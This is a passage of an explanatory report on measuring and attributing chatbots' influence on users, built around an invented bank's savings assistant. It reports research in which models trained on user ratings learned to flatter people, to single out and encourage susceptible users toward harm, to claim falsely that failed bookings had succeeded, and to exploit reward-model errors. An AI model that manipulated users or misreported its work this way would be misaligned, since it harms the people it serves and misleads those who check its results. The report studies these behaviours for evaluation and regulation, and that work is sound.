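A person's description of herself can change in the same way. If the assistant keeps calling a customer a confident investor, she may tick "confident" in the next survey without feeling any bolder. Kim recommends using assessors who haven't seen how the system classified the customer, and notes that after weeks of guidance from the AI, even her answers to a new questionnaire aren't independent of it. Kim gives no data on how often this happens.

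### Giving a language model a person to play

An evaluator creates a simulated user by writing a profile into a language model's instructions. For the invented bank, the profile might describe a cautious 34-year-old who has never held an investment, expects the high-risk fund to return 5% a year and would put 38% of her savings in it. The simulated customer talks to the assistant, and the evaluator then asks what share of savings it would put in the fund.

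Such tests are useful for rare or dangerous cases. At the rate found in Claude conversations, an evaluator would have to go through about 1,300 ordinary conversations to find one with severe potential to distort beliefs. A simulated user can present a delusion in every conversation, and nobody gets hurt if the chatbot encourages it. The bank could also run simulated customers through all 60 of its configurations and choose a few to test on people.

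In both uses, the evaluator is looking for bad conduct by the assistant. Inventing a deadline is bad conduct even when the customer is simulated. How often the assistant would do so with real customers is less certain, since the DeepMind team found more manipulative techniques in synthetic dialogues than in real ones. The riskiest step is to treat the simulated customer's change of opinion as a measurement of what real people would do.

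### How far simulated opinions differ from real ones

Evaluators were using simulated users before anyone had tested them thoroughly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reported that there was no benchmark yet for checking whether simulated users were good substitutes for people in evaluating AI assistants. Several studies have since compared simulated users with real people.

The closest comparison of real and simulated individuals is by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. Six language models then each simulated every participant, given the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting opinion.

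On a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the simulated final opinions were wrong by an average of 0.64 steps for the best model and 0.90 for the worst. GPT-5 Mini's average simulated opinion was only 0.01 steps from the real average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its simulated opinion for an individual was typically wrong by 0.82 steps. Simulated users also changed their opinions more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to participants' own rankings.

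The starting opinion was essential. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six produced final opinions that differed systematically from the real ones. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A profile copied from a marketing category is therefore a poor basis for the bank's simulations. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift" in longer simulations, where errors may build up because each round starts from the previous round's simulated opinions.

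*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Each pair had one reply that had changed the original poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, when half of them had changed the poster's mind. The same chatbot could therefore look dangerously persuasive or fairly harmless depending on which model plays the user.

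Some of this error is unavoidable, since the models knew nothing about the posters beyond what they had written, and a poster may have ignored a good reply. But the models agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging several of them wouldn't solve the problem. The models also gave emotional appeals less weight than people did, so a test that relied on them could underestimate the influence of a chatbot that manipulates people through their emotions.

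Simulated users can also be too easily swayed by repetition in conversations with several turns. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users against a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Ordinary prompted models moved about 8 points further on a 100-point scale in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition moved a simulated user's agreement with internet censorship from 3 to 92. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came second.

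Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that stores a network of related beliefs, each with a probability. A language model splits every message into separate claims, and a fixed rule adjusts the probabilities. The repetitive persuader ranked last against this simulator. That is surely more realistic, but the human participants talked only to GPT-5, so nobody measured how they would respond to repetition. When the team compared the simulators with people who had started from similar beliefs, the network's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary prompted models. The team calls its findings provisional. Its warning about rankings is the more useful result, because companies often use simulated users to choose between versions of a product.

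Simulated users also misrepresent how well systems serve people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic as simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents gave wrong or incomplete outputs at a rate of 31.4% with simulated users, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% across groups of human users. The agents took the right action but got the details wrong at a rate of 32.2% with simulated users, which was within the human range of 23.2% to 45.8%. The highest human rate was among speakers of African American Vernacular English, whose worse experience a single simulated user would have hidden.

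### Checking a simulation against people

The bank can check its simulated customers against its earlier trial. It knows from that trial how three versions of the assistant affected real novices and experienced savers, so it can run simulated novices and experienced savers through the same versions. Suppose it gets these results.

| Invented version | Novices: real effect | Novices: simulated | Experienced savers: real effect | Experienced savers: simulated |
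|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 points | 4 points | 1 point | 4 points |
| Medium | 7 points | 5 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Current | 11 points | 6 points | 1 point | 6 points |

With equal numbers of novices and experienced savers, the simulated average for the current version is 6 points, the same as the real average. The simulation also ranks the three versions correctly. But it misses the difference between the two groups, so the bank can't use it to decide whom to protect.

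Three other checks take little effort. The bank should compare the simulator's errors with those from assuming that nobody changes their mind, an assumption that may be hard to improve on when most people don't. It should include a persuader with no argument to make, as Moore's team did. It should also have the assistant argue for each fund in turn, because a simulated user may be far easier to persuade toward one fund than another. The bank should repeat all these checks when the model behind the simulated users changes.

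### Who can get the data

Anyone with access to a language model can run simulated users, and Pohl and colleagues have released their human data for others to test against. Conversation records are much harder to obtain. Chatbot companies hold them and can collect them at almost no cost, so both large usage studies depended on a company's cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers have published their classifier instructions, so others can repeat the method on different conversations, but they can't check the original results without the original records.

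Outside researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories or install a browser extension. Users then consent to the study and can be asked follow-up questions, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up. Alternatively, the researchers can write the judge and the analysis plan, and the company can run them on its own computers and release only the totals. The researchers could add conversations whose correct labels they already know, to measure the judge's errors without seeing anyone's private messages.

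The records a regulator can obtain depend on its legal powers and on when it asks for them. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so its researchers had to use rated conversations to study the trend. If a regulator waits for a complaint, the relevant records may no longer exist, so it should require companies to keep labelled samples and the judge's error rates.

A regulator should also ask when each group of users received a new model or feature. If the invented bank had switched on the assistant's memory in one region three months before the rest, the regulator could compare how savings changed there and elsewhere over those months. The comparison would be fair only if savings had been changing similarly in both areas beforehand, but it wouldn't depend on which customers chose to use the memory.

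## Finding out whether an effect was designed, learned or brought by users

Chatbot users disagree about why chatbots flatter them. In discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users called it a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. Others thought it was a by-product of training on human feedback, and some held users themselves responsible. All three explanations can be partly true of the same system.

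The invented bank's savings assistant raises the high-risk share by 7 points compared with the page of facts, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank intended this.

### Four meanings of "meant to"

People who ask whether a system is meant to change its users may mean any of four things. Designer intent is what the people who built or deployed the system aimed to change in its users. A training incentive is a feature of training that rewards the system for changing its users, whether or not anyone wanted this. Goal-directed behaviour means that the system chooses its words for their effect on the user, and would choose others if those stopped working. The system effect is the change the system causes in its users, which a randomised trial can establish.

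Each of these can occur alone. Suppose the bank's marketing team writes an instruction to favour the high-risk fund, but a software fault keeps it from reaching the model. The team's purpose then has no effect. Or suppose the provider trains the model on customers' ratings, and bolder customers happen to give higher ones. Training would then reward the model for making customers bolder, but this incentive would have no effect if training ended before the model produced any responses that did so.

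A model that has learned from thousands of sales scripts might change its pitch whenever a customer objects, even though nobody asked it to sell anything and no reward depended on a sale. If customers ignore the pitch, the behaviour is goal-directed but has no effect. Finally, an assistant might list funds alphabetically, which happens to put the high-risk fund first, and customers might choose whatever comes first. Their savings would shift towards that fund without any purpose, incentive or goal behind the change.

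### Incentives and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. The system may still not act on the incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because it learned another behaviour that gets reasonably high reward.

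They use "intent" to mean roughly what this report calls goal-directed behaviour. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about a machine's mind or moral status, and doesn't excuse its designers.

Intent is hard to test for. Under one definition, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to turn out better. Applying this definition requires knowing what the system expects and values, which nobody can read directly off a language model. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world differently. This is more practical to test, because an evaluator can check it from outside by changing what the actions achieve and watching whether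 the system adapts.

A definition of manipulation that requires intent is hard to apply because evaluators haven't agreed on how to measure intent. Without that requirement, though, the definition also covers a system that does something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out different actions.

### Drawing the path from reply to reward

A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive could come from. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what training rewards, and a structure node for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinion. An arrow means that one thing affects another. In the paper's example, a system chooses which posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect how often the user clicks.

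In a chatbot that learns from user ratings, a reply can affect the rating by two routes:

*reply → rating*

*reply → customer's liking for risk → rating*

A clear answer earns a thumbs-up directly, without changing what the customer wants. A reply can also raise her rating indirectly by making her like risk more, because the more she likes risk, the higher she rates the assistant.

The longer route creates what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, which means the system can increase its reward by controlling something along the way. Carroll and colleagues say this incentive exists when a path runs from the system's action, through the thing in question, to its reward. If customers' liking for risk affected what they bought but never how they rated the assistant, the path would not reach the reward, and the system would have no incentive to change that liking. Strictly,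 a path shows only that an incentive is possible, while a missing path rules it out. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that the system also needs the ability to cause the change and a motive for doing so.

To find out whether the longer route increases the share of thumbs-up, we have to separate its effect from that of the direct route. Suppose 50% of the invented bank's customers give a balanced reply a thumbs-up. Now suppose they receive the same balanced reply, but like risk as much as an enthusiastic reply would have made them like it, and 60% give it a thumbs-up.

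*gain through the customer = approval of the balanced reply by changed customers − approval of the same reply by unchanged customers*

The gain is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. Everitt and colleagues write the first quantity as U with the subscript O_d, the reward U for the default action when the opinion O is what it would have been after action d. Keeping the reply the same removes the direct appeal of enthusiasm, so the 10 points come entirely from the change in the customers. If the gain were zero, the path would still exist in theory, but training wouldn't reward the model for using it.

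Developers can remove the incentive by cutting the path. Farquhar and colleagues had the same aim when they trained systems as if preferences followed a natural course. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from users with their original opinions, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The bank's provider could likewise predict the ratings customers would have given with the preferences they had before the conversation, and train on those.

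A system rewarded for later interactions as well as the next one can learn more elaborate ways to influence users. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users with early recommendations, so that later ones catering to the polarised views would succeed more consistently. Rewarding a system only for the next click gives it no incentive to prepare users in this way.

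Whoever draws a diagram has to decide whether a customer's beliefs, wants and mood are separate nodes, and the model may not represent them separately. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied the diagrams to language models. A diagram of the reward doesn't show manipulation that a model has learned by imitating novels or web pages.

It can also miss a company's choices. If the bank tries five versions of the assistant and keeps the one whose customers invest the most, the bank is selecting for influence, even though it trained none of the versions to influence anyone.

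### Training on feedback from susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an incentive is enough to produce manipulation when nobody asks for it. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to the users, and training then made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely.

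The conversations took place in four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed but users couldn't see the error. In the advice setting, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. The fourth setting was political questions.

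The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence, falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the first version of the test, background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those details. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

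Adding safety data to the training did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved benchmark scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

Only some of these results match the longer route in the diagram. The therapy conversations ended after one reply, and the users already wanted encouragement, so the model could earn a good rating without changing what they wanted. In the advice setting, the model could get a better rating later only by influencing what the user did, but the researchers call that setup unrealistic. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models learn to please susceptible users than that they learn to change users to get better ratings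 later.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive him for his supposed benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer, so these justifications may not be evidence of intent. The model had also learned the harmful behaviour without writing any reasoning, so the justifications may have come afterwards.

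These experiments used now-outdated models from 2024 and involved no real users. They show that an incentive can produce targeted manipulation that nobody requested, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

#### Later work with real users' signals

Meta has since described training on signals from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). The company trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction, and combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The Love score sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused.

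*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The designers state that their goal was to increase engagement. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch did so in week-long randomised tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth.

Version 12 shows how a training incentive can diverge from even a commercial purpose. It won more than 70% of comparisons scored by one of the team's reward models and used far more emojis, but real engagement fell. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and set a limit on how high the reward scores should go. None of this establishes that the characters changed what anyone believed or wanted, since people can chat for longer without changing their minds.

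#### Looking for the source of sycophancy

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the causes of sycophancy in human preference data, automated grading and personal profiles. They define sycophancy as agreeing with users when the situation calls for correction or resistance. The study measures what models write rather than any effect on people, but it shows how an evaluator can separate possible causes.

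In three datasets of human choices between replies, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, which fits the usual explanation that models flatter people because human raters prefer flattery. But the margin was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so raters' preference for agreement depends heavily on who they are and what they think their task is.

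Automated grading can reward agreement without anyone intending it. The researchers asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on the rules for each of 20 values, and on rules for the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rules and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original rules for all 20 values.

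The researchers picked these values because they were likely to produce this result, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions. Still, a developer who sincerely wants a supportive assistant could unintentionally train it not to correct people.

### An unintended effect and a designed one

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

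The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

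OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect of a model that flatters them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, which is good evidence that the company didn't want this result. But its other aims may have contributed. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company designed the default personality to be supportive, among other qualities, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. A copy on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

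This account comes from OpenAI itself, which said only that the changes "may have played a part". The company described what the model wrote but did not describe how far users' beliefs or behaviour changed. The episode is therefore good evidence of an incentive that conflicted with a stated purpose, but weaker evidence about its effect on people.

When designers build a chatbot to advertise, its purpose is clear. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested such a chatbot with 179 people, in the experiment that Inside Retail reported on. The system identified the topic of a conversation, built a profile of the user from the chat history, picked a relevant product and instructed the model to mention it subtly in the reply. The researchers didn't retrain the model, so the advertising came from written instructions that anyone with access could read. They randomly assigned participants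 to a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads labelled "Sponsored", running on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

Products appeared an average of 7.87 times per conversation. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Participants also rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. A user's impression is therefore poor evidence of whether a company designed an influence.

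The experiment is weaker evidence of whether the ads worked, because its outcomes were mostly ratings and participants' own descriptions of how the chatbot had influenced them, and each of the six groups had only about 30 people. Twenty-seven participants asked the chatbot about an advertised product, but only seven clicked on any link. The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues are better evidence that designed commercial persuasion can change what people choose.

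An evaluator with only user ratings could not have distinguished these two systems. Users liked both the sycophantic model that OpenAI hadn't wanted and the replies with hidden ads that Tang and colleagues had designed.

### A procedure for tracing the cause

Once a randomised trial has established an effect, an evaluator can look for its source as follows:

1. Read the instructions, the training objectives and the criteria for choosing which version to release. Internal records such as test results and emails may show what people wanted and when they learned of the effect. Save copies early, because the operator can change an instruction in minutes.
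2. Change one component at a time and assign users at random to the resulting versions. Salvi and colleagues, for example, included a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The difference between that version and the chatbot that actively promoted the same books measures what persuasion adds to placement.
3. Test combinations as well. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and the problem seems to have appeared when it put them together.
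4. Check whether the system adapts when influence stops paying.
5. Compare kinds of user, and vary what they bring to the conversation.

The adaptation check in step 4 can test either training or the system in use. To test training, the bank's provider could train two copies of the model on simulated customers. One set of customers would give higher ratings as they became bolder, and the other as they became more cautious. If the two copies learned to push customers in opposite directions, that would show that the reward can steer the model's influence. If both kept pushing the high-risk fund, the push would probably come from something else, such as the bank's instructions.

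An evaluator could test the assistant in use by having a simulated customer say that hearing about past gains puts her off. An assistant with a fixed habit would keep mentioning them. One that was trying to get her into the fund would switch to another argument for it, while one that was only trying to be helpful might suggest other funds. The evaluator should therefore check whether the assistant is still promoting the same fund, because a change of approach alone isn't evidence of a hidden aim.

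For step 5, the evaluator needs to define "brought by users." A trial with a suitable comparison group already subtracts any increase in boldness that customers would have shown without the assistant. Any remaining effect depends on the assistant, but it may also depend on the kind of customer. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models inappropriately agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The users' manner plausibly contributed to that difference, although the models produced the agreement.

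### Taking the invented assistant apart

The bank's instructions tell the assistant to be "enthusiastic about growth opportunities", and its provider trained the model partly on user ratings. In a new trial, the bank replaces the instructions with neutral ones, and the effect on the high-risk share falls from 7 points to 6. The provider then also retrains the model without user ratings, and the effect falls to 2 points.

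How much of the effect the bank attributes to each cause can depend on the order in which it removes them. It removed the instructions first, which lowered the effect by 1 point, and then the ratings, which lowered it by 4 and left 2. Suppose it also tests a version with the original instructions and no user ratings, and finds an effect of 5 points. Removing the ratings first would then lower the effect by 2 points, not 4.

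| Effect in the invented trial | Original instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with user ratings | 7 points | 6 points |
| Trained without user ratings | 5 points | 2 points |

If the bank removes the ratings first, the effect falls from 7 to 5, so the ratings seem to account for 2 points. Removing the instructions next lowers it from 5 to 2, which attributes 3 points to the instructions instead of 1. The two components account for 5 points together in either order, but their shares change because each can partly produce the same effect as the other. A model trained on the ratings already describes the fund enthusiastically, so the instructions add little. They have a larger effect on a model without that training.

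The bank could average the two orders and report 2 points for the instructions and 3 for the ratings. This divides the total fairly, but the whole table is more useful than any single set of shares, because shares don't predict what a particular change would achieve. If the bank can only rewrite its instructions, the effect will fall by 1 point rather than 2, because the ratings will still be there.

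The same thing happens with real models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. When a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the question, the profile added only 3.87 points. When the conversation was with the same user, it added 1.82 points, perhaps because the model had already picked up some of the same information. The size of the profile's effect therefore depended on the conversation. It also varied widely between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

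Changes can also strengthen each other's effects. If two changes add nothing separately but 5 points together, removing either one removes all 5 points, so each appears responsible for the whole effect. Testing each change alone before release would find no problem, which may be roughly what happened with GPT-4o.

With 1,000 customers for each version and a standard deviation of 20, the first 1-point fall in the invented results has a confidence interval of about −0.8 to 2.8, so the instructions may have made no difference while the ratings were in place. Detecting a 1-point fall reliably would take about 12,500 customers across the two groups. The 4-point fall has an interval of about 2 to 6, which is good evidence that training without ratings made a difference.

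It is less clear that the ratings themselves were responsible. When the provider drops them, its other reward signals gain influence, just as adding ratings seems to have weakened OpenAI's main signal. Two training runs can also produce somewhat different models by chance. The provider should therefore train several copies with ratings and several without, and record what replaced the ratings. The bank can't do this alone because it doesn't control the training.

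That leaves the 2 points that neither component explains. Suppose they are the average of a 4-point effect among novices and no effect among an equal number of experienced savers. Many novices begin by asking which fund has grown the most, so the bank gives a random half of the novices a neutral opening question. The effect is 1 point in that half and still 4 points among novices who choose their own question. Most of the 2 points therefore depends on the customers' questions as well as the assistant's answers. The bank can't dismiss it as something customers brought with them, because novices who read the page were just as curious about growth and changed less.

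### Why a cause does not reveal a purpose

The regulator can trace most of the effect to user ratings and still not know what the bank wanted. The provider may have added the ratings to make the assistant clearer, and the bank may not have known about them. Even the instruction about growth opportunities is ambiguous, because its writer may have wanted to sell the high-risk fund or may have thought enthusiasm would sound friendly.

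Designers' purposes can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose nobody at the bank knows about the effect in January. In March, an analyst reports that the assistant is moving novices into the high-risk fund, which earns the bank higher fees, and that training without ratings would reduce the effect. The managers decide not to change the assistant. A trial in April would give the same numbers as one in January, even though the bank has now chosen to keep the effect.

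Knowingly keeping an effect is still different from wanting it. The managers may value the ratings because they make the assistant easier to understand, and regret the effect on novices. The regulator can partly distinguish the two by asking how the bank treated effects that cost it money. If an earlier version had moved customers into the low-fee fund and the bank had corrected it within a week, its failure to correct the current version would be hard to explain as an oversight.

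## Who answers for an effect nobody intended

In the invented example, the regulator has traced most of the savings assistant's influence to training on user ratings, but still doesn't know whether anyone wanted customers to take more risk. How much intent matters depends on which rule the regulator is applying and on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers dispute.

Suppose the ratings taught the model to flatter people. When a novice mentions the high-risk fund, the assistant praises her instinct for investing, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up and puts more money in the fund. In January, nobody at the bank or the model's provider knows about this. In March, both companies learn of the effect from an evaluation and leave the assistant as it is.

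### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this account, the assistant's flattery in January isn't manipulation, because nobody intends it to influence anyone. Whether it is manipulation in March depends on why the companies left it alone. If the bank did so because it wants the higher fees from the high-risk fund, the influence has become intentional. If the provider keeps the ratings only because they make answers clearer, and regrets what they do to novices, it is hard to call the influence intended.

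Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's trick would stop being manipulation as soon as the buyer saw through it. Governments might then prefer teaching buyers to spot tricks over restraining the people who use them.

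He proposes two conditions instead. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons she has for doing so. An app that sends notifications to increase engagement "no matter what" is manipulative on this view, while one that sends them to show users a good reason to open it is not. (In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care.)

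The first condition still requires an aim, which makes the savings case hard to classify. In January the provider wants customers to press the thumbs-up button, and its training favours replies that get them to do so. If the provider doesn't care whether those replies give customers good reasons for their approval, it is manipulative about the ratings on Klenk's account. But the provider has no aim concerning anyone's savings, so the account doesn't cover the effect that worries the regulator. Finding out about that effect in March doesn't create such an aim unless one of the companies starts to want the effect.

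Before the current generation of chatbots, Klenk also suspected that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons. If so, every influence by a chatbot might count as manipulative, and the word would no longer distinguish the flattering assistant from a balanced one. His account is more useful when applied to the companies.

Robert Noggle surveys the wider dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in 2026. Even when the manipulator is a person, manipulation may require little intent. Marcia Baron argues that it can be enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it, and that the manipulator needn't be aware of her aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to give the presents to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't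 consciously intend to.

Noggle sets out several ways to judge an algorithm that learns by trial and error to influence people. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. We could say that it manipulates in a looser sense. Or we could call it manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This last option fits the savings case best, because it covers an effect that the provider never wanted but could have found by reasonable testing.

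| Account | Is it manipulation in January? | Is it manipulation in March? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, if a company now intends the effect and customers can't easily see it | Purpose, and what customers notice |
| Klenk | Perhaps for the ratings, but not for the savings | For the savings too, if a company now wants that effect and is indifferent to customers' reasons | How and why the companies chose their methods |
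| Designer's lack of care | Yes, if reasonable testing would have revealed it | Yes, if the companies could reasonably have prevented it | Tests run or skipped, and what the companies did next |
| No intent required | Yes, if the flattery weakens customers' reasoning | Same as January | Outputs and effects on customers |

The regulator may not have to choose between these accounts. Barnhill suggests, in work that Noggle cites, that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. Here the feature is unearned praise, which leads some customers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The companies can be responsible for that whether or not it counts as manipulation.

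### From accident to choice

It is tempting to say that the evaluation in March turned an accident into a choice. The reasoning is:

1. A company chooses to keep an effect if it knows about the effect, could remove it and leaves it in place.
2. A sound evaluation gives the company that knowledge.
3. So if the company could also remove the effect, leaving it in place after the evaluation is a choice.

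Even if the companies didn't want the effect, they now have to justify it and reduce it if they can, just as a surgeon has to justify a scar she knows an operation will leave. After March, they can no longer tell the regulator that they didn't know about the effect.

The bank can't avoid influencing its customers, since any description of two funds has to mention one of them first, but this doesn't justify a particular influence that it knows about and could reduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded train to answer a similar argument from defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice. Passengers on the train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

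The evaluation also has to be good enough to act on. If the bank's first trial had narrowed the effect only to between −1 and 15 points, the bank would have had reason to run a larger one, but it wouldn't yet have known that it was keeping an effect.

#### The reward for not looking

If companies have to answer only for effects they know about, they have a reason not to measure them. Suppose a trial would cost the invented bank £200,000 and has a 50% chance of finding an effect. If the bank found one, it would have to remove it and lose £2 million in fees. The bank would therefore save an average of £200,000 + 0.5 × £2 million = £1.2 million by not testing.

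A legal duty to test can remove this reward if somebody enforces it. If the fine for not testing is £10 million and the regulator catches 20% of the companies that don't test, skipping the trial costs an average of £2 million, so testing is cheaper. If the regulator catches only 10%, the average falls to £1 million, and the bank saves money by not testing.

The duty must also specify how good the test has to be. A trial with 50 customers, half of them using the assistant, would miss a true effect of 7 points about three times in four. A bank that wanted to find nothing could run that trial and report that it found no effect. The regulator should therefore set the smallest effect that a trial must be able to detect, and ask for the confidence interval as well as whether the trial found an effect.

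Another way to remove the reward is to hold companies responsible for effects whether or not they knew about them. This is simpler in principle, but it relies on people outside the company to discover the effects, and the company holds most of the records. Requiring companies to test produces evidence that helps enforce such a rule.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems outright. Its wording breaks down into four conditions:

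1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

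The second condition covers unintended effects, but the word "purposefully" in the first still seems to require intent. If it means that a person must have chosen the manipulative technique, the ban does not cover flattery that a model learned in training, however much damage it does.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest getting round this by looking for purpose in how the system behaves. They were writing about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already contained both "purposefully" and "effect". By their definition, a system uses purposefully manipulative techniques if training rewards it for changing people, it acts as though it were planning to do so, and people are largely unaware of how it affects them. A regulator could then use experiments to check whether the system adapts when influencing people is no longer rewarded, and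 wouldn't need documents showing that the developer intended to manipulate anyone.

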